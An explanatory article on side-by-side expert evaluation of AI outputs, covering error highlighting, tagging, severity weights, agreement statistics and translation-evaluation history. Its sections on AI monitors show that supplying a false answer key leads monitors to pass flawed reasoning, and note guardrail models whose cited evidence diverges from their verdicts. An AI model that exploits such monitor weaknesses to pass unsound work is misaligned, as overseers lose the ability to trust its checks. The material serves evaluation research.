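# Side-by-side expert evaluation of AI outputs with highlighted and tagged errors

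## What a side-by-side expert evaluation is

Side-by-side expert evaluation is a method for judging text produced by AI models. An annotator with professional or research knowledge of a task compares two outputs for it, marks the errors in each, and decides which is better. An output may be an answer, the written steps a model took to reach it (a reasoning trace), or both. Organizers usually blind the evaluation by hiding which model, method or person produced each output. Researchers use this method when a task has no answer key, or when a correct final answer would not be enough to judge how the model reached it.

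The annotator highlights stretches of text that they judge to contain errors. They give each highlight a tag, which is an error type from a fixed list, and usually a severity, major or minor. They also give a verdict, which is their overall choice between the two outputs or a tie, and explain it in a written reason of a few sentences.

Most studies collect only some of these, but Karpinska and Iyyer (2023) collected all four in *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation*. They had GPT-3.5 translate paragraphs from novels in several ways and hired translators to compare the results two at a time. For each pair, the translators highlighted errors, tagged them with one of six types such as mistranslation or grammar, and noted any serious additions or omissions. They then chose the better translation, explained the choice in two to five sentences,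 and recorded whether it had been clear or difficult.

On 180 source paragraphs, the translators preferred whole-paragraph translation to sentence-by-sentence translation 71.1% of the time. According to the tags, the whole-paragraph translations had 480 mistranslations and 2 inconsistent word choices, compared with 622 and 25 in the sentence-by-sentence translations. The error counts were much closer when GPT-3.5 translated one sentence at a time with the rest of the paragraph in view. This method produced 465 mistranslations, slightly fewer than whole-paragraph translation, and 663 errors of all types, compared with 650. The translators still preferred the whole-paragraph version in 66.1% of comparisons, a clear preference that would be hard to predict from a 2% difference in total errors.

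These translators could check every sentence against an original, but an annotator who reads a model's reasoning must work out what the correct argument would have been. This is one reason to be careful about applying findings from translation to reasoning.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a company screens messages with two harmful-content filters and blocks any message that either one flags. If each filter misses 10% of harmful messages, will the two together miss 1%?

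The answer in Output A is yes, on the grounds that each filter lets through one harmful message in ten, so the pair lets through one in a hundred. The answer in Output B is that it depends on whether the filters tend to miss the same messages, and that the combined miss rate can be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

The combined miss rate is the first filter's miss rate multiplied by the share of those missed messages that the second filter also misses. That share is 10%, which gives a combined rate of 1%, only if the filters fail independently. If both miss the same coded slang, the share could be 100%, and the pair would miss 10% of harmful messages. If the second filter catches everything the first one misses, the pair misses nothing. The combined miss rate can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

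| Output | Highlight | Tag | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "so the pair lets through one in a hundred" | Unsupported assumption | Major |
| B | "anywhere from 1% to 10%" | Calculation error | Minor |

The annotator prefers B and might write, "B identifies what the answer depends on. Its lower limit is wrong, but that wouldn't lead anyone to trust the filters too much. A reader of A would expect a 1% leak when the true figure could be ten times higher."

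Each output has one highlight, so they would tie on a count of errors. Output A's figure could be true if the filters do fail independently, and someone checking only the final number would then accept it. The tag records that the argument doesn't support the number. Choosing a tag also takes judgment. Output B's lower limit looks like an arithmetic slip, but it may come from treating independence as the best possible case, and another annotator could reasonably tag it as an unsupported assumption as well.

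### Pointwise scores and rubrics

The usual alternative is pointwise evaluation, in which the annotator judges one output at a time instead of comparing two. Both kinds of evaluation can use highlights and tags, and pointwise evaluation can be as detailed as anything described above. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), crowd workers highlighted problems in single passages, gave each highlight one of ten error types and a severity, and explained their reasoning. *JuICE* (2026) applied much the same procedure to cultural and linguistic errors in AI answers, with two native speakers marking each answer independently. A highlighted error entered the final dataset only if all the human validators agreed that it was an error.

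A second output can help the annotator notice errors in the first. Someone who reads only Output A may miss the independence assumption, because the text doesn't mention it. Output B brings up correlation, which makes the gap in A hard to miss. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) show annotators several translations at once, partly because finding a mistake in one helps them find mistakes in the others.

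A verdict that one output is better doesn't show whether either is good. One of Karpinska and Iyyer's translators picked a winner while calling the two translations "equally miserable." Some studies add an option for such cases. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on answers grounded in Islamic ethics and had scholars compare its answers blind with those of a baseline model. The scholars could choose A, B, "Tie" for two good answers, or "Both Fail" for two inadequate ones. In the first comparison, 14.4% of judgments were Both Fail. With an ordinary tie option, these would have looked the same as cases where both models did well.

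A rubric is a list of criteria, fixed in advance, for adding or deducting points. For the filter question, it might award two points for naming correlation and one for the correct upper limit, and deduct one for a wrong figure. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the strengths and weaknesses of rubrics and comparison in *JudgmentBench*, a study of legal work. A rubric documents the basis for every point and holds annotators to the same dimensions. However, it works poorly when quality does not divide neatly into parts, and it can miss whatever its author failed to anticipate. For example, a rubric for the filter question without a correlation item would pass Output A. Comparison lets experts consider qualities they recognize but find hard to list, though a ranking built from many verdicts is difficult to break down and audit. Highlights, tags and written reasons document some of the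 basis for those verdicts.

### From Thurstone to translation

Comparison as a form of measurement goes back to 1927, when the University of Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, gave a rule for turning choices into distances. Thurstone had in mind things like handwriting specimens, for which no yardstick of excellence exists. A judge who looks at the same specimen twice will not see quite the same degree of excellence in it both times. Thurstone defined the scale so that these impressions form a bell curve, and took the most common impression as the specimen's position. If two specimens lie far apart, the curves barely overlap and almost every judgment goes the same way. If they lie close together, the judgments split. In symbols:

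S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens, σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the impressions they give, and r is the correlation between the two impressions within one judgment. x₁₂ is the share of choices for the first specimen, converted into standard deviations on the normal curve. If the spreads are equal and used as the unit, and the impressions are uncorrelated, the law simplifies to S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 x₁₂.

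Thurstone explained the intuition with crimes in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, also from 1927. Suppose 90% of judges call crime A worse than crime B, and 55% call B worse than C. The gap between A and B must then be much larger than the gap between B and C. The simplified formula puts them at about 1.81 and 0.18 units. Thurstone then had 266 students compare 19 offenses in all 171 possible pairs, choosing the more serious one each time, with no ties allowed. The resulting scale predicted the original votes fairly well. For example, it predicted that 83% would rate seduction worse than forgery, and 82% had. A few predictions were off by 8 or 9 percentage points.

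Thurstone said that the scale measured seriousness as the students judged it, which might be quite wrong by an objective standard. A win rate, the share of comparisons that one AI method wins, has the same limit. Yang and colleagues also credit Thurstone with observing that people tell two things apart more reliably than they score one thing alone. His law is a scaling rule and does not test that claim. Tests of it came much later, several of them in machine translation.

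Translation researchers began by scoring translations, moved to comparing them, went back to scoring, and have lately returned to comparison. Much of this happened at WMT, an annual conference where research groups submit translation systems for common testing. At its first evaluation in 2006, participants rated translations on five-point scales, according to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021). Ranking was the official method from 2008 to 2016. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) explains that ranking scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so 10 systems make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. Ranking also gives no absolute measure of quality. From 2017, WMT used direct assessment, in which an annotator scores a single translation from 0 to 100.

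As the systems improved, these scores stopped separating good translations from very good ones. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators re-examine outputs from the 2020 campaign using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which experts mark error spans with a type and a severity. For English to German, the official scores had placed one of three human translations last among the ten re-examined entries, while MQM placed all three at the top. Professional translators who only gave a score from 0 to 6 also put those three on top, so error marking doesn't fully explain the improvement. The case for MQM rests on Freitag and colleagues' further argument that any score already depends on errors the rater has noticed, and that recording those errors lets other people derive their own scores, using weights that suit their purpose.

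WMT adopted MQM in 2021, but MQM is slow and needs trained annotators. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) introduced ESA, a cheaper protocol that keeps the highlights and severities, drops the error types and adds an overall score. ESA was 32% faster than MQM. By 2025, WMT was using it with professional annotators for all but two language pairs (Kocmi, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

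Later protocols brought back comparison and combined it with error marking. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, showed professional translators two translations side by side and had them mark both under MQM. Zouhar and colleagues did the same for ESA with up to four translations on a screen. WMT (2026) announced contrastive human evaluation as one of the year's largest changes. The side-by-side versions of MQM and ESA are not quite the full protocol, because they derive the ordering of the outputs from marks or scores instead of asking the annotator for a verdict, and they don't require a written reason.

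### Measuring agreement

If two experts read the same pair and disagree, at least one of their verdicts is weak evidence about the outputs. Researchers therefore have several annotators judge the same items and report inter-annotator agreement. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which the annotators gave the same judgment. It can be badly misleading when one judgment is much more common than the others.

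Suppose two annotators label 100 answers "safe" or "unsafe." They agree on 80, which sounds respectable, and each says "safe" 90% of the time. Two people who handed out labels at random at those rates would both say "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of answers and both say "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa expresses how far the observed agreement exceeds chance, as a fraction of the most by which it could:

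κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ −0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so these two annotators did slightly worse than chance. These totals are only possible if both said "safe" on 80 answers and each flagged 10 answers that the other passed. They did not agree on any unsafe answer, and those are the answers that matter in a safety evaluation. If five of their 10 flags had been on the same answers, raw agreement would have been 90% and kappa about 0.44. If the labels were split evenly between safe and unsafe, 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80, so kappas from datasets with very different proportions are not directly comparable.

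Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to three or more annotators and estimates chance agreement from their pooled labels. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It allows for missing judgments and can weight some disagreements more heavily than others, so that "A is better" against "B is better" counts more than "A is better" against a tie. In the example above, where both annotators use the labels at the same rates, all three statistics are about −0.11.

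Measuring agreement on highlights requires a further adjustment because annotators decide where each highlight begins and ends, as well as whether to make one. Two people may mark the same mistake, one by highlighting a single word and the other by highlighting the whole sentence. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a version of Krippendorff's alpha for such freely drawn spans.

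A side-by-side evaluation can give a consistent overall result even when experts' agreement on individual items is low. In the study by Sencar and colleagues, three scholars judged 150 prompts in each of three comparisons. Their agreement was low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.142), but each scholar favored the newly trained models over the baseline. With agreement that low, a single verdict is weak evidence about its prompt, but the average over 150 prompts can still consistently favor one model. The three scholars had led the teams that wrote the training answers, so their common preference may partly reflect a shared idea of what a good answer looks like.

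Yang and colleagues warn that annotators may reach high agreement by converging on surface features that have little to do with quality. Two annotators who both take independence for granted would also agree completely on Output A, because neither would mark an error in it.

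## Highlighting where the reasoning goes wrong

To get consistent error highlights, organizers must first decide what annotators can mark. The usual choices are a free span (any continuous stretch of text), a whole sentence, or a numbered step. Organizers also need rules for awkward cases, such as a missing argument or an approach the model tried and then dropped.

### Spans, sentences and steps

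*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) defines a span annotation as a start point, an end point, a category and an optional reason. Crowd workers marked errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and soccer reports that models had written from data. Their instructions were to mark the longest continuous span, meaning the whole fact instead of a single word, and to skip anything they were unsure about. The marked spans averaged 50 characters.

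*Error Span Annotation* has a looser rule for translation. Annotators separately highlight the word or rough area where each error appears. Even this rule can be hard to follow. In one example, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with the German verb for entering data. The wrong verb also led to the wrong auxiliary several words away, so the annotator marked one mistake twice. The same problem arises in an argument when step 9 contradicts step 3, because the error involves both steps.

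Whole sentences have fixed boundaries, so every annotator judges the same units and standard statistics such as Cohen's kappa apply. Kasner and colleagues note that these statistics don't apply to free spans. The drawback of using whole sentences is that one sentence can contain both a good point and a mistake. In the filter example, highlighting Output B's whole answer would mark both the wrong lower limit and the best idea in either output as errors.

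Numbered steps follow the argument more closely. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked three AI models to solve physics problems in numbered steps, with one logical operation per step, so that an annotator could record an error's location as a single number. However, the model determines where each step begins, and two models may divide the same argument differently. A solution in tidy steps may also be easier to follow than the unedited reasoning a model produces before it answers, so results from one may not apply to the other.

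### Scoring overlap

With free spans, researchers usually measure agreement by how much the marked text overlaps. Suppose one annotator marks 40 characters and another marks 100 characters that contain those 40. The overlap covers all of the first mark and 40% of the second. These two shares are the precision and recall, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = (2 × 1.00 × 0.40) / (1.00 + 0.40) ≈ 0.57

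The two annotators may have found the same error, yet their F1 is only 0.57. If the shorter mark were 20 characters, it would be 0.33. A middling F1 can therefore come from different habits about where to start and end a mark, as well as from disagreement about what is wrong.

By default, Kasner and colleagues count the overlap between two highlights only if their tags also match. When seven of them annotated the same 12 texts, their average F1 was 0.444. They had written the guidelines themselves, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the low score.

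F1 also fails to credit two kinds of agreement. The first is when two marks are adjacent but don't overlap, which scores zero even if they point to the same problem. The gamma statistic handles this by pairing up the marks and measuring how far apart they are in position and category, with a correction for chance. The seven authors' gamma was 0.399. The second is when both annotators correctly leave a text unmarked. For texts that at least one annotator left blank, Kasner and colleagues use a separate score of 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of marks the other annotator made. The score is 1 if both found nothing and 0.25 if one found nothing and the other marked three errors.

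Some studies count any overlap as a match, which avoids the boundary problem but favors annotators who mark more text. *Error Span Annotation* compared its annotations with those from an earlier MQM campaign that had marked several times as many errors in the same translations. The MQM marks overlapped with 93% of the new marks, but the new marks overlapped with only 29% of the MQM marks, so the first figure alone would suggest that the two groups had found nearly the same errors.

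### Omissions

When a model leaves something out, there is no wrong text to highlight. Kasner and colleagues consider spans a poor fit for omissions and recommend combining span annotation with another method. *Error Span Annotation* adds a special MISSING marker to each translation, which annotators can highlight like any other word. The number of omissions correlated with the annotators' overall score at −0.45, close to the −0.52 for major errors and much stronger than the −0.20 for minor ones.

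In mathematics, *STEPS* (2026) instructs an AI annotator to mark the segment immediately before the gap. Yeadon and colleagues, by contrast, count a missing derivation or an unsupported but plausible claim as an error only if a false statement follows in the solution.

That rule makes labels easier to defend, but it can leave weak arguments unmarked. An annotator following it might not mark Output A in the filter example, because the output's unstated assumption could be true. If the evaluation is meant to test whether a model gives safety assurances it can't support, the rule would hide the most important flaw in the output.

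### Which error to mark

An early mistake often makes everything after it wrong. If annotators mark every false statement, one mistake in step 2 can produce ten highlights, even if the model reasoned correctly from step 3 onward.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) has annotators split each step of a puzzle solution into a premise and a conclusion. A false conclusion is labeled a deductive failure if the premise is true, since the error is new, and a compounded failure if the premise is also false. Other labels cover flawed premises that happen to lead to correct conclusions ("fortuitous correctness"), sound steps, and steps that only restate something. The labels make it possible to trace an error through the whole solution, but the annotator has to judge every step.

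Marking only one error per output takes less work. *SearchAuditor* (2026), which studies AI agents that search for information, has annotators mark the earliest error that directly established the failure and ignore its later symptoms. They also mark a tolerance span around that error. To choose the error, annotators must judge what caused the failure, and an output may contain several mistakes that could have caused it.

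Yeadon and colleagues ask annotators to mark the first false step, so annotators don't have to judge whether it affected the answer. In the example they gave annotators, step 2 has a body falling from a height of 2R when the height in the problem is R, and the solution uses 2R consistently after that. Step 7 contains a separate mistake about relative displacement, and this second mistake causes the wrong final answer. Annotators should still mark step 2 because it is the first false step.

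The first-error rule works well for judging whether an argument is sound and where it first fails. It is less useful for choosing between two outputs, because an output with one error and an output with ten can each receive a single mark. In a side-by-side evaluation, the annotator would also need to mark later independent errors, or explain in the written reason how the rest of the two arguments compare.

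### Approaches the model tried and dropped

Reasoning traces often contain false starts, where a model tries a method, finds that it doesn't work and switches to another. Yeadon and colleagues don't treat the false start itself as an error, but they do mark any false claim made along the way. For example, if a model applies conservation of energy and then abandons the approach, the annotator marks that step only if the model applied it incorrectly.

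*TrajAudit* (2026) has a more lenient rule for coding agents. A step counts as an error only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction, so an agent can consider several hypotheses, some of them wrong, without being marked for an error.

The choice noticeably affects the results. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 solutions that reached the correct answer but contained a false step. In eight of them, the model made the false claim in an exploratory branch or repaired it before the conclusion. In one, the model claimed that a matrix had rank one, calculated several steps later that the rank was *d*, and went on to the correct result. Many of these eight would probably count as sound under the more lenient rule.

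Sometimes the text doesn't contain enough information to apply either rule. In *ARBOR* (2026), four language-model researchers checked steps that an automatic method had flagged as reasoning failures. They couldn't decide from the text in 11 of the cases about abandoned branches, roughly an eighth of those sampled. With an "undecided" option, reviewers don't have to guess in such cases.

### Agreement on the exact step

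Yeadon and colleagues ran a pilot to find out which judgments annotators could make reliably. The lead author annotated nine solutions as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then independently judged 18 other solutions to six difficult physics questions.

| Judgment | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 0.930 |
| Does the solution contain an error? | 0.859 |
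| Which step has the first error, within one step? | 0.643 |
| Which step has the first error, exactly? | 0.434 |

The annotators mostly agreed on whether something was wrong but agreed much less on where the error was. In their discussions, they disagreed most about how to treat exploratory reasoning, and the pilot led to the rule about false starts described above.

The annotators had also rated each solution's coherence and chosen an error type. Coherence received its most common value in 92.2% of judgments, so it hardly distinguished one solution from another. Two of the error types accounted for 74.5% of the choices. Yeadon and colleagues dropped both fields and kept only the correctness of the answer and the location of the first error. Their experience suggests trying out a list of tags before building a study around it. It doesn't show that error types are useless in general, since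 a different list might have worked better.

The figure for agreement within one step looks better than it should, because near matches happen by chance more often than exact ones. Yeadon and colleagues later checked this with AI models that were looking for the first error. Allowing a one-step difference raised the models' success rate by 11 percentage points, but it would have raised that of random guesses by 14. After a correction for chance, the looser criterion made almost no difference.

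The pilot was small, but the main study had similar trouble. Physicists labeled 174 of its 237 solutions, and two AI models labeled all of them through a structured debate. The two sets of labels agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79.3% of the time. When both named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. The lead author then resolved the disagreements without seeing whether the physicists or the models had proposed each label.

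Higher figures elsewhere may reflect easier cases. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the decisive error in long records of AI agents at work. On one set of records, Fleiss' kappa for the exact step was 0.674. However, that set includes only the 86 records for which at least two annotators had already agreed on the step, and leaving out the cases where all three disagreed raises the figure.

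### Giving annotators the correct answer

If organizers know the correct final answer, giving it to annotators might help them. Yeadon and colleagues tested a version of this with AI monitors, which are models that check another model's reasoning. Eight monitors read 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. Of these, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong final answer, and 24 had a correct final answer but a false step in the reasoning.

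The monitors first worked without the correct answer. In another condition, they received it along with a warning that a solution can reach the correct answer through bad reasoning. This raised the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged by 30 percentage points. On the 24 solutions with a correct answer and a false step, the share they flagged fell by 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20-point fall to a 3-point rise. There was no evidence that having the answer helped the monitors find errors in solutions that reached the correct answer.

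The overall improvement can be misleading. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions that a monitor flags and the share of sound ones that it passes. With the answer, the monitors averaged 0.796, up from 0.637. A program that only compared the final answer with the key would have scored 0.888, but it would have missed all 24 solutions that reached the correct answer despite a false step.

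Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the monitors false answers, presented as known to be correct. For 82 solutions with a wrong answer, they supplied that same wrong answer as the key. The monitors' flagging rate was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key and 39 points lower than with no key. In 98 of the 177 cases where a monitor had previously found the exact first error without help, it passed the solution as error-free when given the matching false key.

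Conversely, when 50 sound solutions were paired with a wrong answer key, flagging rose by 58 points. In 83% of the new flags, the monitor marked a step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong, although the study's labels counted every step as sound. The monitors seem to have started from the mismatch with the key and then picked a step to mark as the error.

Human experts might behave the same way. If they know that a solution's final answer is correct, they may read it more charitably, and if they know that it is wrong, they may mark a step that is merely unusual. The experiment didn't include human annotators, so it is only a reason to test this. Wrong answer keys are also a practical concern. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the benchmark's questions and found 16 with reference answers that were incorrect or physically defective.

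One possible safeguard is to collect the annotators' marks before showing them the answer key. When the monitors gave a verdict first and then saw the true answer, they located the exact first error in 41.8% of flawed solutions. The rate was 37.9% when they had the answer from the start and 26.1% when they never saw it. But seeing the answer led them to withdraw some correct flags on solutions that had a false step but a correct answer. Organizers who try this with people should therefore keep the marks from before and after the key is shown. The study's own labels may have the same weakness, because the people and models who produced them had access to the answers. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made subtle errors easier to miss in solutions with correct answers.

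### The time it takes

Marking errors in long reasoning is slow. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had four annotators with software expertise examine 148 records of AI agents searching the web or fixing bugs. The annotators went through each model call and tool call in order and found 841 errors. For each error, they recorded its location, quoted the evidence, chose a category, described the problem and rated its impact.

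A web-search record took about 30 minutes to annotate and a bug-fixing record about 40. Four rounds of verification brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes. At those rates, the whole dataset took at least 270 hours. By comparison, annotating a paragraph of translation took a median of 29 seconds with *Error Span Annotation* and 38 seconds with MQM. The agent records were far longer, averaging hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments), so the annotation time for most reasoning traces should be somewhere in between.

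In a side-by-side evaluation, the annotator has to mark two outputs. For records like these, a pair could take 60 to 80 minutes before any checking, though the second record may go faster once the annotator understands the task.

Deshpande and colleagues report high agreement, based on reviewers changing only 5% to 6% of the log entries they checked. This measure differs from the 0.434 in the physics pilot, where the annotators worked independently. A reviewer may accept an existing label that they probably wouldn't have chosen themselves. Most entries in the dataset also had no error, and leaving one of those unchanged counts as agreement.

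### What a highlight proves

A highlight shows that an annotator objected to a piece of text, but the objection may be wrong. Kasner and colleagues reviewed 108 of their crowd workers' marks and judged 49 (45%) fully correct. Another 17 had the wrong category, and 31 were incorrect. These workers had passed a qualification test but were not experts, so the figure may not hold for specialists. It is still a good reason to have a second person check a sample of the highlights.

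A correctly highlighted error may have had no effect on the model's answer. Yeadon and colleagues examined the 24 solutions with a correct answer and a false step, and found only two with an error in the argument that supported the answer. One of the two answered a question about whether a resonance frequency goes up or down when someone puts a mute on a violin. The model correctly said that it goes down, but attributed this to a decrease in amplitude instead of the mute's added mass. In the other 22 solutions, the model repaired or abandoned the mistake, made it in a side remark, or made a slip that didn't change the result. In one case, the same wrong factor appeared twice and canceled out.

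Experiments that insert a step into a model's reasoning raise a similar problem. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models sometimes carried on without engaging with the inserted claim. Two human annotators classed these cases as bypassing the claim, but under the study's original instructions to an AI judge, they counted as self-correction. The judge agreed with the annotators' consensus on 20.3% to 84.2% of cases, depending on how its instructions were worded. An annotator who highlights such a claim as false is right, but the model may never have relied on it. Written reasoning may also fail to reflect the computation that produced the answer, so a highlighted flaw in the written argument may not be where the model went wrong.

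A highlight also doesn't show what decided the annotator's judgment. *Error Span Annotation* tested annotators' attention by replacing part of a translation with random words. Annotators scored the damaged version lower than the original in 86% of cases, but highlighted the damage in only 56%. In at least 30% of cases, then, the score fell without the damage being highlighted, so the highlights alone would have missed the most obvious reason for the lower score.

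*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap between verdicts and evidence in guardrail models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. Its benchmark includes reasoning traces that contain harmful details even though the final response refuses the request, such as one that describes ways to hide mace from airport security. Each label comes with one continuous passage quoted from the text as evidence. The best guardrail model had an F1 of 84.26% for its safety verdicts on reasoning traces, but the overlap between its evidence and the benchmark's was only 14.88%. This overlap is calculated like the 40-and-100-character example above, but it is based on shared words regardless of their position.

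The overlap can be low even when the model reached the right verdict for the right reason, because a long trace may contain several harmful passages, any of which would justify calling it unsafe. Choosing evidence is even harder for safe traces, which made up 54% of the total, because no single passage shows that the rest is harmless. The benchmark's labels and evidence also came mostly from three other AI models. Wu and colleagues brought in humans only when no model in the majority had quoted a passage that appeared in the text.

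A more direct test would be to correct the highlighted sentence, leave the rest of the output unchanged, and ask new annotators to compare the two outputs. If they still preferred the other output as often as before, the highlighted error probably didn't decide the original verdict.

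## Tagging errors by type and severity

Severities can distinguish two outputs with the same number of errors, as in the filter example, and tags show what kinds of mistakes each output contains. Assigning severities and tags takes time and gives annotators more to disagree about, and some protocols leave out the tags.

### Building a tag list

MQM offers a large catalogue of translation error types from which organizers choose. According to Freitag and colleagues' summary, its research guidelines recommend keeping only the types relevant to the research question, because irrelevant types add ambiguity and mental effort. Organizers can also provide decision trees and test annotators on a calibration set with known errors.

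Freitag and colleagues developed their list with translators who knew MQM, then ran a pilot. After the pilot, they added a "non-translation" tag for segments so garbled that listing individual errors would be meaningless. They left out the "critical" severity that many MQM schemes include because what counts as critical depends on the application, and they expected the line between critical and major to be highly subjective.

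A list of error types that works in one field may not suit another. *Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows* (Silva, Buchicchio and colleagues, 2024) proposed a separate list for Asian languages to make up for shortcomings in MQM's types. The physics pilot described above dropped all its error types after two of them accounted for most of the choices.

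A starting list for model reasoning might look like this. The examples are mistakes about the two filters, each of which misses 10% of harmful messages.

| Tag | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | The argument starts from something untrue | "Each filter misses 1% of harmful messages" |
| Invalid step | The conclusion doesn't follow, even if the premises are true | "Each misses 10%, so together they miss 20%" |
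| Unsupported assumption | The argument needs a claim that may be true but that nothing supports | Multiplying the two rates as if the filters fail independently |
| Calculation error | The method is right and the arithmetic is wrong | "10% of 10% is 0.1%" |
| Contradiction | Two statements in the output can't both be true | "The pair misses 1%" in one place, "the pair misses 10%" in another |
| Omission | Something the answer needs is missing | Giving a range without saying what it depends on |
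| Unsafe content | The text would help someone do harm | Listing slang that gets past both filters |

The definitions of error types overlap. Output A relies on the filters being independent without supporting this, omits the possibility that they miss the same messages, and reaches a conclusion that doesn't follow from the figures in the question. An annotator could reasonably call this an unsupported assumption, an omission or an invalid step. When one stretch of text contained several errors, Freitag and colleagues had annotators mark the most severe or, if the errors were equally severe, the type that came first in the list. This rule makes labels more consistent, but it also makes the totals depend on the order of the list.

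A test based on meaning would be more informative. For example, annotators could tag an error "unsupported assumption" if adding one plausible sentence would repair the argument, and "invalid step" if no such sentence exists. They could use "omission" only when nothing on the page is wrong.

Unsafe content doesn't fit well in a list of error types. Accurate advice on evading a filter may contain no reasoning error, and a sentence can be both false and dangerous. If annotators can choose only one tag, they can't record both problems. It would be better to ask about unsafe content in a separate yes-or-no question.

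Even with a good list of tags, annotators use them differently. Six professional translators tagged the English-to-German data for Freitag and colleagues, each with about the same amount of text from every system. One tagged relatively few accuracy errors but often used the tag for awkward style, which another translator barely used. Among the six who tagged the Chinese-to-English data, the strictest on fluency gave more than three times as many penalty points for it as the most lenient. A side-by-side evaluation limits this problem because the same person tags both outputs, but comparing tag totals from two studies with different annotators brings it back.

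### MQM's types, severities and formula

The version of MQM that Freitag and colleagues used has five main error groups. Accuracy covers mistranslations, omissions, additions and untranslated text. Fluency covers grammar, spelling, punctuation and similar problems. The other groups are terminology, style and locale conventions, such as the format of dates and currencies. It also has tags for non-translations, errors in the source text and anything else.

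W3C's *MQM Terminology* defines severity by an error's effect on the usability of the text. In Freitag and colleagues' version, a major error may confuse or mislead the reader because it changes the meaning significantly or appears in a prominent place. A minor error is noticeable but doesn't mislead. Annotators can also mark something as neutral to record a personal preference without a penalty.

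The score of a segment, usually a sentence or a few sentences, is the sum of its penalties:

score = 25 × non-translations + 5 × other major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × minor punctuation errors

The third term excludes punctuation. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, so scores run from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for the worst. When there are several annotators, the final score is the average of their scores. In the filter example, Output A scores 5 and Output B scores 1.

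Punctuation has a low weight because most such errors, like the wrong style of quotation mark, don't affect the meaning. A punctuation error that does change the meaning counts as major and gets the full 5-point penalty. In the scheme used by Transius, a center for legal and institutional translation at the University of Geneva, a punctuation error in a sensitive passage can likewise be critical. Equally small errors in model reasoning, such as a misplaced decimal point or a missing minus sign, can reverse the answer.

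Severity also depends on what the reader will do with the output. Output B's lower limit of 1% is a minor error if the worry is that a company will trust its filters too much. The same error could matter more if the company is deciding whether to pay for a third filter, because it hides the possibility that the first two already catch everything. Organizers therefore need to tell annotators what the output is for before asking them to rate the severity of its errors.

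### How weights can decide a ranking

Suppose one output has a single major error and another has four minor ones. With the usual weights of 5 for a major error and 1 for a minor one, they score 5 and 4, so the output with the major error is worse. If a major error weighs 3 instead, the same annotations give scores of 3 and 4, and the order reverses.

Published severity weights differ enough to change which output wins. *Preliminary Stage*, a guide to MQM, gives default multipliers of 0, 1, 5 and 25 for neutral, minor, major and severe errors, and lets organizers weight each error type as well. The guidelines that Freitag and colleagues started from recommended 0, 1, 10 and 100. An output with one major error beats an output with seven minor ones under the first set (5 penalty points against 7) but loses under the second (10 against 7).

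Freitag and colleagues chose a weight of 5 for major errors after trying weights from 1 to 10. For each weight, they resampled their data to see how stable the ranking of translation systems was. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart. This statistical result doesn't imply that readers find a major error five times as bad as a minor one, or that 5 is also the right weight for physics solutions or safety arguments.

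In the published breakdown, the weight given to minor punctuation errors seems to decide the order of the top two machine systems for English to German. The best system, from Tohoku University and its partners, scored 2.02 penalty points per segment, and the runner-up, from the phone maker OPPO, scored 2.25. Punctuation accounted for 0.067 of the first score and 0.013 of the second. Almost all punctuation errors in the study were minor. If they had carried the normal minor weight of 1 instead of 0.1, the scores would have been about 2.6 and 2.4, and OPPO would have ranked above Tohoku.

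Most of the ranking was less sensitive to the weights. Freitag and colleagues found that counting only major errors put the systems in nearly the same order as the full formula, while counting only minor errors could give a very different order. In Chinese-to-English translation, one of the two human translations ranked second of ten entries overall but last on minor errors, although the minor-error scores were so close (0.74 to 0.82) that their order means little. Weights matter most when the outputs are close in quality.

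The formula also doesn't adjust for length, which causes trouble with reasoning traces. As *Error Span Annotation* points out, if a text with two major errors is repeated, its penalty goes from 10 to 20, even though the quality hasn't changed. A model that writes long traces therefore has more chances to lose points. Dividing the penalty by length would correct for this but would reward padding.

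Repeated errors also need a rule, because a model may state a false premise once and then restate it five times. Transius penalizes a repeated accuracy or terminology error only once per text. W3C's terminology includes a similar option, which gives reduced weight to errors with the same wording and the same type. Neither rule covers a new false statement that follows from an earlier one, so organizers still need to decide how to treat such errors.

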